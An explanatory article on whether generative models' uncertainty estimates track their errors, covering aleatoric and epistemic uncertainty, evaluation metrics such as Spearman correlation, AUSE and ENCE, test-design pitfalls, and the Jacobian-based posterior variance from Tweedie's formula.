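# Does a generative model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

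## What does an uncertainty estimate from a generative model measure?

A generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a collection of data and can then produce new data of the same kind. Such models generate photographs, speech, molecules and text, and reconstruct medical images from a scanner's raw measurements. Some outputs contain errors, such as a generated dog with five legs or a reconstructed scan showing a lesion the patient does not have. Checking every output by eye is slow and often impossible, so researchers compute an uncertainty from the model itself and hope it will be high where the output is bad.

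Whether this works depends on two choices that are easy to leave vague: which uncertainty one computes, and what one means by bad.

### How the models produce data

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which learn to undo damage. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0, and $x_t$ changes from an almost clean image to pure noise. Adding the noise involves no learning. The learned part is the denoiser, a network that receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise that was added. Training penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise.

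Many clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is an average over all of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) shows formally that the ideal denoiser returns the mean of the noise given $x_t$, which also determines the mean of the clean image. When the noise is heavy, that average is a blur of many possible images.

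Generation starts from pure static and repeats a small step:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \eta_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers, and $\eta_t$ is fresh noise. After tens or hundreds of steps, the result is an image. Some samplers leave out the fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

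Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise sample to a data sample and trains a network to predict the velocity along it. To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities to data. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that the best network again returns an average, here over all velocities compatible with the current point. If the noise is Gaussian, flow matching is equivalent to diffusion up to a rescaling of time, according to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), so most of what holds for one holds for the other. Variational autoencoders are older and generate a sample in one step. An encoder maps each input to a distribution over short codes, a decoder maps codes back to data, and decoding a random code gives a new sample.

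All three can run with or without an extra input. Unconditional generation draws a sample from the learned distribution. In conditional generation, the network also receives something the output should fit, such as a class label, a caption or a blurred photograph, and it learns from pairs of inputs and outputs. When the input is an incomplete or noisy measurement of a real thing, the task is an inverse problem.

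Many systems use classifier-free guidance, which affects any uncertainty estimate based on the spread of conditional samples. Guidance scales the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions by a weight $\omega$. When $\omega$ is above 1, the outputs follow the condition more closely and vary less, but Lai and colleagues point out that they no longer come from the true conditional distribution. A user can therefore shrink the spread by raising $\omega$, even though the model has learned nothing more about the answer.

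### Uncertainty about the output and uncertainty about the weights

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is the distribution of an unknown quantity given the evidence. In research on generative models, the word refers to distributions over two different unknowns.

The posterior over outputs treats the network as fixed and describes uncertainty about the clean signal, given a noisy state $x_t$ or a measurement. If a blurred number plate fits both an "8" and a "B", a perfect model would produce each some of the time, and the posterior variance would be high at the pixels where the two characters differ. The denoiser estimates the posterior mean, and one can recover the variance from the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.

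For the posterior over parameters, the unknown is the weights and the evidence is the training data. A different random start or a slightly different training set would have given different weights that fit about as well. Current diffusion models have from a hundred million to over a billion weights, too many to compute the exact posterior, so researchers approximate it. For example, they train several networks, or fit a Gaussian around the trained weights whose width depends on how sharply the training loss curves there (the Laplace approximation). In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) then run the same starting noise through several plausible sets of weights, and assign that noise a high uncertainty if the resulting images differ a lot.

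(Variational autoencoders add a possible confusion, since in that literature "the posterior" usually means a third thing, the distribution of codes for a given input.)

The two posteriors correspond roughly to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, for which the standard reference is Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability that remains for a fixed model, because of noise or because the input lacks the necessary information, as with the number plate. Epistemic uncertainty is about the model itself, as when two trained networks disagree about what a rare bird looks like. The usual definition adds that more training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty.

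### The law of total covariance

A standard identity in probability separates the two kinds. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, write it for a single denoising step:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[x_{t-1}\mid x_t,\theta]\big)$$

A covariance matrix holds the variance of every pixel on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how much each pair of pixels varies together. The left side is the total variability of the next state when both the noise and the weights may vary. The term with the expectation outside is the aleatoric part, which measures how widely each plausible model spreads its own predictions, averaged over the models. The last term is the epistemic part, which uses only the mean prediction from each model and measures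 how far those means scatter.

The identity holds for any predicted quantity, such as the brightness of one pixel. In a simple example, only two models are plausible, and they are equally plausible. One predicts a mean brightness of 100 and the other 106, each with a standard deviation of 2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread within a model (aleatoric) | (2² + 2²) / 2 | 4 |
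| Scatter of the two means around 103 (epistemic) | (3² + 3²) / 2 | 9 |
| Total | 4 + 9 | 13 |

Someone who has only one of the models and samples it a thousand times will measure a variance of about 4 and miss the epistemic variance of 9. This is the usual situation. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) notes that standard diffusion models give access to the aleatoric part and generally not to the epistemic one. Someone who pools samples from both models will measure 13 but can't tell from that number alone how much of it is epistemic. If more training data moved the means to 102.5 and 103.5, the epistemic part would drop to 0.25 and the aleatoric part would stay at 4.

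The table does not include the true brightness. If the pixel's true value is 130, both models are badly off, but every variance stays the same. This kind of uncertainty measures variability, and experiments are needed to find out whether variability goes along with error.

In a diffusion model's standard sampler, the aleatoric term for one step is the variance of the fresh noise added at that step. The noise schedule sets this variance in advance, so it is the same for a good image and a bad one. The posterior variance of the clean signal is also called aleatoric, but it depends strongly on the particular noisy sample $x_t$ and can differ from pixel to pixel. One paper's "aleatoric uncertainty" may therefore be a constant set by the schedule, and another's an informative map. The epistemic term varies between samples and acts like additional noise. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable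 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) treats it this way for molecules, with uncertainty about the denoiser adding $\eta_t^2$ to each step's variance $\sigma_t^2$.

### How firm is the distinction?

The law of total covariance is a theorem, but the labels on its terms are a disputed convention. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a die roll, a textbook case of pure chance. If the roll is treated as a physical process instead, the uncertainty that looked irreducible becomes a lack of knowledge about the throw. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual view contains contradictions.

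Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where only two models remain possible and each predicts a different outcome with complete certainty. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, as it does in the covariance formula, it is very high. It is close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, because the evidence has already ruled out all but two.

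Adding training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proved this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, but the model must predict the label at another place, where it equals a hidden bit. More data from the first place provide no information about that bit, so the uncertainty stays at its maximum, yet a single observation from the second place removes it. Similarly, a million more scans of healthy brains may teach an imaging model very little about tumours.

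Young also proved that disagreement between separately trained networks, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays positive. In another training regime, the disagreement reflects only the scale of the random starting weights. An ensemble's disagreement may therefore reflect how its members were optimised. Such estimates can still be useful, but labelling a term in a formula "epistemic" does not show whether its value can be trusted.

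### Four ways for an output to be unreliable

A reconstruction is "unreliable" when it is far from the true signal. For example, a reconstructed image of a patient's knee should match the real knee. If a complete scan of the knee is available, a researcher can subtract the reconstruction from it to get a pixel-by-pixel error map, then compare that with the uncertainty map.

Generated pictures have no original to compare them with. Jazbec and colleagues try to detect unreliable samples, by which they mean samples of poor quality, with visible artefacts or a subject that nobody can identify. They are judging how an image looks, and an image can look bad without misrepresenting anything in particular.

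Gupta and colleagues try to identify samples that fall outside the training distribution. In their example, the training data are points on a plane, in nine clusters arranged in a square grid. A diffusion model trained on these points places most of its new points in the clusters but some in the empty space between them, in effect blending two kinds of data into one that does not exist. The same idea applies to inputs, such as a brain scan given to a network trained only on knee scans. Recognising an unfamiliar input is a separate task from judging an output, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input well.

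Text can also be false even when it is fluent and typical of the training data, such as a sentence that gives the wrong year for a treaty. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) reviews a comparison of eight language models. In that comparison, the variety among repeated answers was the more informative signal of non-factual output, although the available techniques struggled with subtle inconsistencies.

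An output can easily have one of these faults without the others. A reconstructed image of a knee may show a crisp, anatomically ordinary ligament where the patient has a tear. The image is excellent in quality and closely resembles the training data, but it is wrong in the one respect that matters to the surgeon. A molecule unlike any in the training set may still be stable. If an uncertainty estimate catches one fault, that is only weak evidence that it catches the others.

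Unconditional generation has no single correct output, so a sample's error can't be measured directly. A generated image of a black swan, for example, has no correct image to be compared with. Researchers therefore need a substitute for error, and they mostly use one that evaluates a whole batch. They discard the most uncertain samples and check whether the rest are statistically closer to real data. Conformal methods, which adjust intervals until they contain the true value at a specified rate, also require a true value. Jazbec and colleagues note that the versions built for inverse problems do not carry over directly to unconditional samples.

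### Doubt about a sample and doubt about the whole model

Some recent work uses the same terms for a different question, which is how well the learned distribution as a whole matches its target. Morales and colleagues trained diffusion models on a toy dataset of eight clusters in a ring, with 30 random starts for each of several network depths. The measured match with the real data varied more from run to run when there was less training data. A developer can use this variation to judge how far to trust a benchmark score for an architecture.

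In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) start from a problem in particle physics, where a generated distribution may serve as the background against which a new particle would stand out. They fitted a bell curve to samples from a bell curve, so the model had exactly the right form. A statistical test still rejected it once the test set grew larger than the training set, because a fit to finite data is never exact. When they included the uncertainty of the fit in the test, it accepted a sound model on test sets up to ten times larger. This does not address what they call model bias, the error of a model family that cannot represent the truth however much data it gets. A physicist can use the result to decide whether the background as a whole is good enough, but not to identify which individual generated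 collisions are implausible.

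## How do researchers test whether uncertainty tracks error?

When the true image is known, researchers can compare the uncertainty and the error at each pixel of a reconstructed scan. They can also average each quantity over the pixels to get one uncertainty and one error for the whole scan.

Researchers can run a similar test on unconditional models, even though the finished samples have no correct version. They add noise to a real photograph, use the denoiser to estimate the clean image, and compare the estimate with the original to measure the denoising error. Even if the model's uncertainty tracks this error, it may not identify bad images generated from pure noise.

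Researchers can compare uncertainty with error by ranking or by calibration. The ranking is good if uncertainty is higher where error is higher, whatever the scale. For good calibration, the stated uncertainty must match how large the errors tend to be. A good ranking is enough for a radiologist deciding which part of a scan to check first, but a surgeon who wants to know whether a tumour's edge could be 3 mm off needs calibration too.

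### Ranking: Spearman correlation

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman correlation. One sorts the pixels by uncertainty and again by error, replaces each value with its position in the sorted list (its rank), and correlates the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R_u, R_e)}{\sigma_{R_u}\,\sigma_{R_e}}$$

$R_u$ and $R_e$ are the ranks by uncertainty and by error, and the denominator contains their standard deviations. A value of +1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Only the order counts, so doubling or squaring every uncertainty does not change the result. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses rank correlation for this reason, to separate how informative the uncertainty is from how large it is. Some studies instead report Pearson correlation, which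 measures how close the relation is to a straight line. It uses the raw values, so a few very large errors can dominate it.

The result depends heavily on which pixels researchers include. Suppose an image has ten pixels, six showing empty background and four showing tissue.

| Pixel | Uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Six background pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Tissue A | 1 | 4 |
| Tissue B | 2 | 3 |
| Tissue C | 3 | 2 |
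| Tissue D | 4 | 1 |

Within the tissue, ranking the pixels by uncertainty exactly reverses their ranking by error, so the Spearman correlation is −1. Over the whole image, it is about +0.85. The background pixels tie in both lists and share the average rank of 3.5, while the tissue pixels take ranks 7 to 10 in both. If we subtract the mean rank of 5.5 from every rank, the products of the pairs add up to 55 and the squares in each list add up to 65, so the correlation is 55/65, or about 0.85. This high score reflects only the obvious fact that tissue has more error and more uncertainty than empty space.

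*Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?* (Ribas and Oliveras Tous, 2026) compares two uncertainty maps for a diffusion model that predicts a patient's later brain scan from an earlier one. The first map is the spread across twenty runs of the prediction. The second measures how much the denoiser's response varies when noise is added repeatedly to a single prediction. Over the whole volume, the twenty-run spread had the higher Spearman correlation with error, 0.559 against 0.518, and it did better on 210 of 211 scan pairs. But background fills three quarters of these volumes. Inside the tissue, the single-prediction method did better, though its correlation was only 0.349. Someone who relied on the whole-volume figures would therefore choose the worse method for brain tissue and overestimate how well either method works there.

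The remedy is to score only the region of interest, defined without looking at the errors. Ribas and Oliveras Tous scored only voxels (3D pixels) brighter than 2% of the intensity range in the earlier scan. They fixed that threshold in advance, and their comparison hardly changed at 1% or 5%.

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate will not reach a correlation of +1 with the errors. A pixel with a standard deviation of 10 can still have an error near zero, because high uncertainty only makes large errors more likely. When the true standard deviations barely differ between pixels, even the correct values will have a correlation close to zero. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) therefore advises against using the correlation for validation, or for comparing methods, without a target value. Researchers can get a target by simulation, drawing an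 artificial error for every pixel from its stated uncertainty and calculating the resulting correlation.

### Finding the worst errors

Users often care more about catching the worst errors than about ranking all of them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well uncertainty picks out those errors. Ribas and Oliveras Tous label the 5% of voxels with the largest errors as positives. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen other voxel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only 5% of voxels are positives, many flagged voxels can be false alarms even when AUROC is fairly high. Background also inflates AUROC. In the ten-pixel image, the worst pixel (A) has a higher uncertainty than the six background pixels but a lower one than the other three tissue pixels, so AUROC is 6/9, or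 0.67, over the whole image and 0 within the tissue.

A more direct measure is the overlap between the most uncertain pixels and the most wrong ones. In *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) added noise to small photographs, reconstructed them with a flow-matching model, and compared five uncertainty methods. They counted how many of the 30% most uncertain pixels were also among the 30% with the largest errors. Flagging pixels at random would catch 30% of the worst pixels. The methods caught between 34% and 50%, depending on the method and the amount of noise, so even in the best case half of the flagged pixels were not among the worst. The overlap also depends on the cutoff. In the ten-pixel image, the four most uncertain pixels are also the four most wrong, but neither of the two most uncertain pixels is among the two most wrong.

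Lv and colleagues also ranked whole images by their total uncertainty, which tracked error much better than uncertainty at individual pixels did. At the lowest noise level, their own method, which derives the variance from the network's Jacobian, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 across images but only 0.37 across pixels. *Forecasting Brain Tracer Distribution from Pre-Contrast MRI* (Liu, Ottesen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with uncertainty correlating with error at 0.54 within a scan but only 0.33 across patients. Flagging a bad output and locating the errors within one therefore need separate tests.

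### Removing the most uncertain items

Another test removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and tracks the average error of those that remain. If the uncertainty is informative, the average falls. The best possible curve, called the oracle, comes from removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, gave it a formal definition, which in simplified notation is

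$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{E_u(\alpha) - E_*(\alpha)}{E(0)}\,d\alpha$$

where $E_u(\alpha)$ is the mean error left after removing the most uncertain fraction $\alpha$, $E_*(\alpha)$ is the mean error left by the oracle, and $E(0)$ is the mean error before any removal. Zero is the best score. For the ten-pixel image, the curves look like this:

| Pixels removed | Mean error left, removing by uncertainty | Mean error left, oracle | Tissue only, removing by uncertainty |
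|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Removing pixels at random would leave the mean error at 1.00 on average. Over the whole image, removing the most uncertain pixels first therefore looks useful from the second pixel on. In the tissue, every removal raises the mean error of the remaining pixels, because the pixels with the lowest error are removed first.

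AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, uses the same kind of curve but does not subtract the oracle. Coverage is the fraction of pixels kept, and risk is their mean error. A model with small errors everywhere will have a low AURC even if its uncertainty is random, so AURC measures the model and its uncertainty together. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) raises a similar objection to AUSE, arguing that a more accurate model can get a lower AUSE with the same correlation between uncertainty and error. It recommends Spearman correlation for comparing models. Dividing by $E(0)$ answers part of the objection, since halving every error then leaves AUSE unchanged. But AUSE still depends on the shape of the error distribution, because a few huge errors among many small ones give the oracle a steep curve that is hard for the model's uncertainty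 to match.

### Calibration: binned errors and interval coverage

To test whether uncertainties have the right size, one can sort the pixels by stated uncertainty, divide them into bins, and compare each bin's uncertainty with its actual error. If a bin's pixels have a stated standard deviation of about 10, their typical error should be about 10 as well. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, summarise the comparison in one number, the expected normalised calibration error:

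$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j - \mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}$$

$\mathrm{RMV}_j$ is the square root of the average stated variance in bin $j$, and $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$ is the square root of the average squared error. A bin with an $\mathrm{RMV}_j$ of 10 and an $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$ of 14 contributes 0.4.

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) averages the gap between uncertainty and error without dividing by the uncertainty. It therefore depends on the units of the data, so comparing UCEs from different studies is of little use, but the UCE can show progress within one study. In *ASPIRE*, Orozco, Siahkoohi and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the speed of sound in the brain from simulated ultrasound and used the standard deviation of 512 samples at each pixel as the uncertainty. Their UCE fell from 1.61 to 0.49 over four rounds of refinement. The trend is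 easier to interpret than the values because their printed formula compares a squared error with a standard deviation, which have different units. The definition by Levi and colleagues avoids this mismatch.

Interval coverage is a simpler test. The researcher turns each uncertainty into an interval that should contain the true value at some rate, such as 90%, and counts how often it does. Because coverage is an average, high coverage in one region can offset low coverage in another. Suppose three quarters of a scan is background and the intervals contain every background value but only 60% of the tissue values. Overall coverage is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, which matches the 90% target even though the tissue intervals are much too narrow.

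Calibration measures often disagree. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) compared a wide range of them on methods that adjust uncertainties after training. The same method often improved one measure and worsened another. The paper recommends reporting several measures, since a researcher who can choose any measure can easily find a favourable one.

### Good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other

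In a study by Liu and colleagues, the model's uncertainty was useful for ranking errors but very poorly calibrated. They predicted how a contrast agent injected into the spinal canal would spread through the brain over the following hours, using only a scan from before the injection and the elapsed time. A flow-matching model made ten predictions for each later scan, each from a copy of the first scan with slightly more noise or different noise, and they used the spread of the ten predictions as the uncertainty. Within a scan, the spread correlated moderately with the error. But intervals of one standard deviation on either side of the mean contained the true value in only 22.9% of voxels, compared with 68.3% for a Gaussian.

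The size of the spread depended on the amount of starting noise, which the researchers chose. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere, multiplying every spread value by about 3.4 would correct the coverage without changing the ranking.

Conversely, a model can be calibrated without ranking pixels by error. If it assigns every pixel the same uncertainty, equal to the typical error over the whole dataset, its ENCE is zero, but its uncertainty doesn't show which pixels are wrong. Levi and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the uncertainties vary, which would expose this case.

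They also found a less obvious example, in which the uncertainties vary at random. The true values follow a standard Gaussian. For each value, the model draws a random number $z$ from another standard Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero, with width $|z|$. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, so the model's intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level, even though their widths are unrelated to the errors. A binned test would detect this, because errors would be no larger in the bins with large stated widths than in the others.

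Intervals calibrated to a target coverage can still track error poorly. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict the size of the reconstruction error at each pixel. They then multiplied all its predictions by a single factor, chosen so that the resulting intervals reached a target coverage on 50 held-out knee scans. On the test knees, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual error was only 0.26. When they divided each image into 100 patches and averaged the correlations within the patches, it fell to 0.12. The factor set the average width of the intervals but could not change which pixels had the widest ones. A second method, which learned the upper and lower limits directly, reached 0.72 and 0.79 on the same two measures for the same knees.

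### When there is no true answer

The batch test for freely generated images needs a control. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 images, discards the 2,000 most uncertain, and measures how closely the other 8,000 match real images. The researcher then repeats the measurement after discarding 2,000 of the original 10,000 at random instead. Comparing the filtered 8,000 with the full 10,000 would be unfair because the measures shift with the number of images.

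The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to recognise objects converts every image into a list of numbers, called features, and one computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

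A lower FID means the generated and real images have more similar statistics. FID measures image quality and variety together, so researchers often add precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image. Recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of some generated image.

Discarding uncertain images can easily raise precision and lower recall. If a model is uncertain about unusual dogs, the filter will remove good pictures of rare breeds along with deformed dogs. The remaining images look better on average but cover less of the real variety, so FID may rise or fall. A gain over random discarding shows that the uncertain images were less like real ones as a group, but not that any particular discarded image was bad. A fault that barely changes the features these metrics compare, such as a sixth finger,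 may not affect the scores.

### Test designs that make uncertainty look better

Apart from counting background, several other choices can raise a score without making the uncertainty more useful.

Pooling pixels from images of different difficulty can make uncertainty seem to track error within images when it doesn't. Suppose two images are the same size, and every pixel in the harder one has both higher error and higher uncertainty than any pixel in the easier one. If uncertainty and error are unrelated within each image, the pooled Spearman correlation is still about +0.75. Even if uncertainty ranks the pixels within each image in exactly the reverse order of their error, the pooled correlation is about +0.5. Pooling is fine for testing whether uncertainty identifies hard images, but it can't show that an uncertainty map locates the errors within an image. Ribas and Oliveras Tous avoid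 this problem by computing the correlation separately for each volume and then averaging.

Smoothing can also have a large effect on the result. Giannakopoulos and colleagues blurred both the uncertainty map and the error map before comparing them, and reported Pearson correlations of about 0.9 for brain scans at fourfold acceleration and above. Without the blur, the correlation was 0.39. Blurring is reasonable because no map can predict random noise at single pixels. But the higher correlation measures how well the method identifies regions with large errors, which is easier than identifying individual pixels with large errors.

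Uncertainty and error can also agree simply because both tend to be large at edges, where brightness changes sharply. A simple edge detector might therefore get a respectable score. To check for this, researchers can remove the part of the ranking that edge strength explains and correlate what is left. On lung CT scans, this reduced the correlation for the twenty-run spread from 0.69 to 0.41 in the study by Ribas and Oliveras Tous, so edges explained much of the agreement, but a good part remained.

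A more serious problem arises when researchers use the model's own samples as the true images. The test images then come from the distribution the model has learned, so the test cannot detect what the model has got wrong about real data. For one model trained on ImageNet photographs, Ribas and Oliveras Tous found that the correlation between posterior variance and denoising error was +0.06 on the model's own samples but −0.13 on real images.

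Sometimes the same runs supply both the uncertainty and the error. If a researcher runs a model twenty times, the spread gives the uncertainty map, and the difference between the average and the truth gives the error map. A run that puts a bright spot in the wrong place increases the spread there and pulls the average away from the truth, so the two maps agree partly because they share that run. Ribas and Oliveras Tous acknowledge that their main comparison favours the twenty-run spread for this reason. They therefore also scored each method against the prediction it would accompany in practice. The spread still scored higher over the whole brain volume, 0.552 to 0.520.

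Researchers can also drop ambiguous cases before scoring. If experts disagree about the type of a cell in a microscope image, researchers might understandably remove the image because it has no agreed answer. But users most need a warning in these cases, and the score on clear cases is weak evidence of whether they would get one.

Repeated scans of the same people can make a small difference between methods look more certain than it is. One participant in the brain dataset contributed 21 scan pairs, which are far from independent. Ribas and Oliveras Tous simulated data with a known difference and computed 95% confidence intervals as if every scan were independent. The intervals contained the true difference only 57% of the time, so the researchers resampled whole participants for their real comparisons.

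## How does a model's Jacobian give a posterior variance?

A denoiser returns one estimate of the clean signal, but the estimate's sensitivity to small changes in the noisy input also indicates how uncertain it is. If a slight change in the input barely affects the estimate, the clean value is nearly certain, whereas a large effect means that several clean values are still plausible. For Gaussian noise and an ideal denoiser, an exact equation relates this sensitivity to the uncertainty.

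### Tweedie's formula

Take a single pixel first. Its noisy value $y$ is the clean value $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of clean values, the density of noisy values is

$$p(y) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(y;x,\sigma^2)\,dx$$

where $\mathcal{N}(y;x,\sigma^2)$ is a bell curve centred on $x$. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to $y$ multiplies it by $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p(y)$ turns the integral into an average over the clean values that could have produced $y$:

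$$\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}$$

Solving for the average gives Tweedie's formula:

$$\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}[x\mid y] = y + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log p(y)$$

The derivative of the log-density, called the score, points towards values where noisy data are more common. The best estimate of the clean value is therefore the noisy value moved in that direction. An ideal denoiser computes this estimate, $\mu(y)$.

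### From the mean to the variance

The variance follows from one more derivative. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $x$ is $p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(y;x,\sigma^2)/p(y)$. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to $y$ is

$$\frac{x-y}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu(y)-y}{\sigma^2} = \frac{x-\mu(y)}{\sigma^2}$$

Raising $y$ slightly thus makes clean values above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. The effect on the mean is

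$$\mu'(y) = \int x\,\frac{x-\mu(y)}{\sigma^2}\,p(x\mid y)\,dx = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2\mid y]-\mu(y)^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x\mid y)}{\sigma^2}$$

The posterior variance is therefore $\sigma^2$ times the slope of the ideal denoiser. For a whole image, the same steps give a matrix:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial\mu(y)}{\partial y}$$

The matrix on the right is the Jacobian. Each diagonal entry times $\sigma^2$ is the posterior variance of one pixel, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal) gives one number for the whole image. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used an equivalent formula to measure uncertainty in denoising. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) extended it to skewness and all higher moments.

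A diffusion model also shrinks the signal as it adds noise, which changes only the constant. The factor $\sigma^2$ becomes $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the derivative is that of the estimated clean image with respect to $x_t$. (Some methods differentiate with respect to the network's weights instead, which concerns the posterior over parameters.)

### A signal with two possible values

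Suppose the clean signal is +1 or −1 with equal odds and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. An input $y$ is $e^{8y}$ times as likely to have come from +1 as from −1. The posterior mean is therefore $\tanh(4y)$, and the posterior variance is $1-\tanh^2(4y)$.

| Noisy input | Ideal estimate | Slope of the denoiser | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
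| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.000 | about 0 | about 0 |

When the input is 0, both values are equally likely, so the denoiser returns their average, which is never correct. The denoiser's slope is steepest there. When the input is 0.5, the odds favour +1 by about 55 to 1.

The last row shows that the posterior variance can be tiny for an unfamiliar input. A value of 3 lies four standard deviations above the nearest clean value, and fewer than one training input in 60,000 would be that large. The posterior variance is still almost zero, which is correct, because if the signal can only be +1 or −1, an input of 3 must have come from +1. The variance measures the spread of the clean values in the training distribution that could plausibly have produced the input, so it can be small even when the best of them fits the input poorly.

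### The version for flow matching

Flow matching mixes data $x$ and Gaussian noise $z$ in the proportions $x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,z$, so $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is clean data. Dividing by $t$ gives the clean signal plus noise with standard deviation $(1-t)/t$, and the identity above applies. Rewriting the derivative in terms of $x_t$ gives the result that Lv and colleagues derive:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid x_t) = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid x_t]}{\partial x_t}$$

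A flow-matching network predicts a velocity $v$, from which the estimated clean image is $x_t+(1-t)v$. Substituting this and taking the trace gives a score for the whole sample with $d$ pixel values:

$$U = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\,\big[\,d+(1-t)\,\mathrm{div}\,v\,\big]$$

The divergence, $\mathrm{div}\,v$, is the sum of the derivatives of each velocity component with respect to its own coordinate. It is positive where nearby points spread apart as they follow the flow and negative where they draw together. Where neighbouring noisy images converge on nearly the same clean image, the divergence is strongly negative and the uncertainty is low.

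The factor in front of the Jacobian becomes very large near $t=0$. Lv and colleagues also apply the formula to a generator that turns noise into an image in one step, using $t=0.01$, where the factor is about 98. An error of 0.01 in a single derivative then changes the variance by almost 1, which is the largest variance that a pixel scaled between −1 and 1 can have. An ideal network would also give nearly the same variance for every starting noise, because an input that is 99% noise contains very little information about the image, so the posterior is close to the distribution of the whole dataset. Differences in variance between samples may therefore be due in good part to the network's imperfections.

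### Why the variance ought to track error

If the denoiser returns the posterior mean, its error is $x-\mu(y)$. The average squared error over all clean images that could have produced $y$ is then, by definition, the trace of the posterior covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\mu(y)\rVert^2\mid y\big] = \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y) = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\frac{\partial\mu(y)}{\partial y}$$

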